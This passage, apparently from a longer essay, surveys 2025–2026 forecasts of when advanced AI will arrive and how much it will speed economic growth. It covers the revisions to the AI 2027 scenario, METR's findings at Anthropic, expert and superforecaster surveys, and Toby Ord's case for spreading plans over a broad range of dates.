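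Epoch AI has similarly argued that automating ordinary work across the economy will matter more than automating research. Its *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of all economically useful tasks. Passing 30 percent a year takes about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The extreme scenario, in which AI does 27 percent of human work by itself, gives 15 percent growth. When they start from the same amount of automation, models built by optimists and by cautious economists differ less than their forecasts do.

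### Slow adoption

Many sceptics have more doubts about how quickly AI will be adopted than about what it will be able to do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect the economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

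History supports those who expect growth to rise slowly. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the first successful desert races. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

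Productivity growth in these scenarios depends heavily on adoption. If AI could do half of all tasks by 2030, as in the extreme case, but people used it for only 20 percent of that work, as in the modest case, productivity would rise by about 5 percent instead of 14. The other 9 points would come later, as more companies learned to use it. In late 2025 only 18 percent of American firms used AI, though they employed about a third of workers.

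AI may spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to replace their machinery and rebuild their floors around electric motors, whereas a company can rent an AI system over the internet the day it comes out. That advantage is greatest in office work and much smaller in hospitals, courts and building sites, where licensing, liability or the need for physical equipment would still slow adoption.

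### The next decade and the eventual scale

Slow adoption affects when AI's effects arrive, though people often treat it as evidence about how large they will be. Jones expects only modest effects on growth for the next decade or two, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains. But he also thinks AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He told Stanford alumni in May 2026 that a change that takes thirty years instead of five can still be very large in the end.

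How much AI adds to growth over the next decade depends mostly on how many tasks it can do, how many companies use it, and how much time or money it saves them. Economists can measure all three as they change, so Acemoglu, Korinek and Epoch AI could in principle settle much of their disagreement by 2030.

The eventual scale depends on whether people will always have to do some essential tasks, and nobody can measure that yet. If machines did 95 percent of all tasks perfectly and people did no more of the remaining tasks than before, output would rise about 3.6-fold, using Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution between tasks. That is well short of the fourteenfold rise in output per person since 1820. If every displaced worker could switch to the remaining tasks, output could rise about 70-fold. Growth therefore could not accelerate forever if people always had to do some tasks, but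 the change could still be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

The dangers may also arrive before the benefits, because large gains require machines to take over nearly all the weak links, which takes time, while serious damage may require breaking only one. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of an AI with superhuman programming skills that helps a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an AI could exist decades before the gains in economic growth became noticeable.

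## 2025 and 2026: Forecasts of arrival and planning for a wide range of dates

If an AI with dangerous skills could do serious damage decades before growth speeds up, the time left to prepare depends on when that AI arrives, however slowly companies adopt it. Forecast arrival dates have moved much closer since the disputes of 2016. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner described the shift in a 2025 essay, summarised by Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in ten to twenty years and wanted to start preparing because preparation might take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within thirty years and thought it too early to work on controlling it. By 2025 many of the firmest believers in long timelines had moved to what used to be the short view, expecting human-level AI in ten or twenty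 years.

Few forecasters now deny that AI better than people at nearly all intellectual work could arrive within a generation, but they disagree about whether it is imminent. The older argument that even distant AI deserves attention is still relevant, because the forecasts with the earliest dates have moved by years at a time, both earlier and later.

### How *AI 2027* slipped and came back

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Many readers took the title as a prediction. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that 2027 was the single year his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thought most likely. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 during the writing, and the other authors' medians were later in the 2020s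 or in the early 2030s.

The team then forecast a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
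| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to help less with research before that point. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At that rate, the scenario's one-year transition from automated coding to superintelligence would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

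The forecast dates then moved earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's measure, the length of the software tasks AI can complete, from 5.5 months to four. He had also expected that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the task length to one year.

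By August the team preferred a different method, based on how many times faster AI makes programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals, so that

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a twentyfold speed-up for an Automated Coder. The gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting point. An earlier METR study had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the wait is 33 months.

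METR then published a report that changed the team's forecasts again. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) recounts that METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

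In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over the world's best human team with no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but they argue that AI companies should slow it.

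### Doubts about 2027

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but within weeks he explained in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) why he had become less comfortable with them. His main objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which does not show that an AI good at that research would soon be good at everything else. Progress in other fields may need data that nobody can collect quickly. The report gives someone who already expected such a limit no reason to change their mind.

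He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR found that bigger training runs did not explain it, but did not rule out extra computing power for experiments, which a company would naturally buy if its researchers were getting more done. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, or 30 percent of their computing power, to avoid going back to an older model. By the same calculation, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

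In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks behind these forecasts favour tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's internal data show that the length of real tasks its agents could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest.

Tadepalli's doubt about the step from AI research to everything else bears directly on the claim about scale, because that claim requires AI that can invent in every field. The doubt does much less to lower the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts that chance a little below 50 percent and worries that some people have gone from thinking superintelligence in 2027 is possible to expecting it.

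### Different milestones, different dates

Other forecasters give much later dates, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | What the AI has to do | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Outdo the best human team at AI research | 2027 |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | Be able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs | 2034 |
| Toby Ord, March 2026 | Be able to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and double the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
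| Ege Erdil, 2025 | Do all remote work | 2045 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The milestone is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

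The median expert saw an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that it happens before 2100, as do the 25 percent chance by 2039 and the 75 percent chance by 2065. A forecaster who gave exactly these answers would see roughly a one in three chance overall by 2046 and an even chance by about 2057. Even the latest forecast in the table therefore supports the claim that such AI could plausibly arrive within a generation.

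Forecast dates depend heavily on the milestone. The same experts gave a median of 2030 for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time, twenty years before their date for AI that beats professionals at everything. But different milestones don't explain all of the disagreement. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace people in 99 percent of remote jobs was 2027. Erdil's median for nearly the same thing is 2045.

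The claim about scale concerns AI that can take over invention in general, so the relevant milestones are AI that matches top experts across all cognitive work and Ord's doubling of the pace of science and technology. An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher counts only if it quickly leads to one of those. The claim about timing has to use a date for the same kind of AI, so the panel's 2050 date is more relevant than any forecast about coding. None of these milestones requires physical work, so AI could reach all of them while physical jobs such as wiring and nursing still held back the economy.

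The economic effects also depend on when AI is put to use. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives Alexander's chances for AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs as 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He sees a 50 percent chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to. On his estimates, widespread use would come in roughly the mid-2040s, though AI able to do the jobs might exist much earlier.

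The expert panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be a technology of the century, like electricity, 24 percent that it would be a technology of the millennium, like farming, and 11 percent that it would be on the scale of the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35 percent chance of an effect at least as large as farming's by 2040, yet the panel's answers imply only about a 20 percent chance that its demanding milestone will be met by 2039. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but many of the experts seem to think AI could transform the world without beating top professionals at everything.

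The panel's dates may be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. The panel has also tended to underestimate progress. In April and May 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could already complete 3.1-hour tasks at that rate.

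Short-term scores are only partial evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected such AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks. But someone could expect rapid gains and still think the remaining abilities will take decades, and that view would take a long time to refute.

### Ord's case for a broad timeline

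Ord thinks that choosing between short and long timelines is a mistake for most people. He argues that the evidence is too thin to fix a date, and that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their probabilities over a wide range of dates. Someone who chooses a narrow range has to believe that almost none of the well-informed people who disagree could understand the question better. Many of those people also draw on evidence from fields that no single person can judge.

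Experts' own timelines are already broad. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he saw only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 (the 10 percent date) to some time after 2050 (the 90 percent date). Ord calculated that this forecast gave a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would therefore have about a one in three chance of planning for the right one.

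Ord's 80 percent interval for the arrival of advanced AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks a policymaker who understood such a distribution would say that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Someone who hears only "2030" will expect it around then, and will consider the forecaster discredited if the year passes without it. Ord expects some of this reaction in 2027 because so many people know the title of the AI 2027 scenario.

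Experts share much of their evidence, so they may also share a mistake that averaging their views will not remove. In the November update, every author moved their dates mainly because of one report, most of whose key reasoning was redacted. This is a reason to make a timeline even broader than the average of the experts, as Ord's is broader than Kokotajlo's.

Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts think that is possible too. The other is to wait for clearer evidence. As in the argument from lead time, he argues that by then it would be too late for anything but the crudest measures.

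He recommends hedging instead. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for the chance that advanced AI arrives soon, because the world is least ready for that. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety are close to the opposite mistake, and may be betting on an early arrival rather than hedging.

If transformative AI came in 2028, the leading companies, the main technology and the American president would probably be the same as now. By 2035, a financial crash might have removed the current leaders, China might be making its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. A plan that depends on today's companies or officials will be less useful the longer the wait. Ord would therefore spend less effort following daily AI news and be less willing to compromise his values to please whoever is in charge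 now.

### Slow work and fast work

Some of the most useful work takes years to show results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It took 17 years to pass 10,000 members, and he thinks it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. When Allan Dafoe described AI governance to him about ten years ago, only a handful of people worked on it, and now hundreds do.

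Ord, who once thought it was too late to write another book, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and reach enough readers to matter, so it keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

The same reasoning applies when comparing two projects. As an invented example, suppose a fast project takes a year and is worth 10 units of benefit regardless of when AI arrives. A slow project takes five years and is worth 20 units if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise.

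| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Fast project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (Ord's figure) | 10 | 16 |
| 50 percent | 10 | 10 |
| 80 percent | 10 | 4 |

On Ord's timeline, the slow project has a 20 percent chance of being wasted but is still the better choice. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast probably puts that chance well above 50 percent and should choose the fast project. The choice also depends on the size of the payoff. If the slow project were worth only 12, the fast one would be better even if the chance of waste were 20 percent.

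Unlike one person, a field can fund both fast and slow work, and each further project of the same kind usually adds less than the one before. Suppose the chance is 50 percent, so that the first project of either kind adds 10 units, and each further project of that kind adds 10 percent less than the one before. After five fast projects, a sixth adds only 5.9 units, while the first slow one still adds 10. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive soon might therefore still do more good with slow work if nearly everyone else has chosen fast work. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the risk that AI arrives first.

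Unfinished work may also be worth something. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that capable AI systems could continue a half-completed research programme. Without such programmes, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. This assumes that AI can do good research before it becomes dangerous, and that somebody still has time to direct it. In the example, if the slow project were worth 5 units when unfinished instead of nothing, it would be the better choice until the chance of early arrival passed 67 percent.

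### Whether to plan for the early dates

A more cautious planner might ignore the median and prepare for the 10 percent date, as engineers build defences against rare floods. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate covered the next twenty years, long enough to build a research field. Ord's 10 percent date is only three years away, and by August 2026 Kokotajlo's 10 percent date for an Automated Coder was January 2027. Planning only for dates this close would rule out nearly all long-term work, although on Ord's timeline there is a 90 percent chance of having longer. The 10 percent date is useful for deciding what must be ready first, such as security at AI companies and emergency powers for governments, but it is a poor guide to other planning.

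Another view is that near dates deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra person makes more difference. The danger is also greater, because AI companies and governments will have had little time to learn how to control it. In the example of the two projects, suppose the fast one is worth 15 units if AI arrives within five years and 10 if it does not. The fast project is then the better choice when the chance of early arrival is above 40 percent, rather than 50.

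Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor accept both points but think they leave out a lot. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), they compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With later arrival, more people and money could be devoted to the problem. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by about 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments would also have longer to notice the danger, so the community's own efforts might matter less.

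They also roughly estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent better if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Preventing a takeover would therefore be worth more in the 2035 world. A researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point there would have to cut it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good.

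MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers, who can start at once, can probably meet that standard and should concentrate on the next few years. They think donors should look further ahead, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. Work on problems other than AI takeover, such as the concentration of power, probably does the most good if advanced AI is more than ten years away. MacAskill and Taylor call the piece a rough research note, and its estimates rest on political judgements about matters such as China's influence. The division of labour they suggest does not depend on the exact figures.

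Near-term work may also transfer better than long-term work. A researcher trained to deal with AI in 2027 can work on other problems if it comes in 2040, but a project that needs until 2040 has no fallback if AI arrives in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 would allow, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

*Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) argues that better forecasts would help with these choices less than they seem to. It estimated that people had already spent at least dozens of years of skilled work, and possibly hundreds or thousands, on the question of when AGI will arrive. A forecast is useful only if it might change what someone does. In the first version of the two-project example, raising the chance of early arrival from 20 to 30 percent changes nothing, because the slow project is the better choice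 either way, but raising it from 45 to 55 percent reverses the choice.

Many measures, such as protecting AI companies from theft or training more safety researchers, make sense on any of the timelines in the table. For these, another year spent forecasting the date would add little. That argument applies less to research that measures what AI can do now. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's dates more than anything else in 2026. They would have been useful even to someone with no timeline, because they showed how much of its own development an AI company had already handed over to AI.
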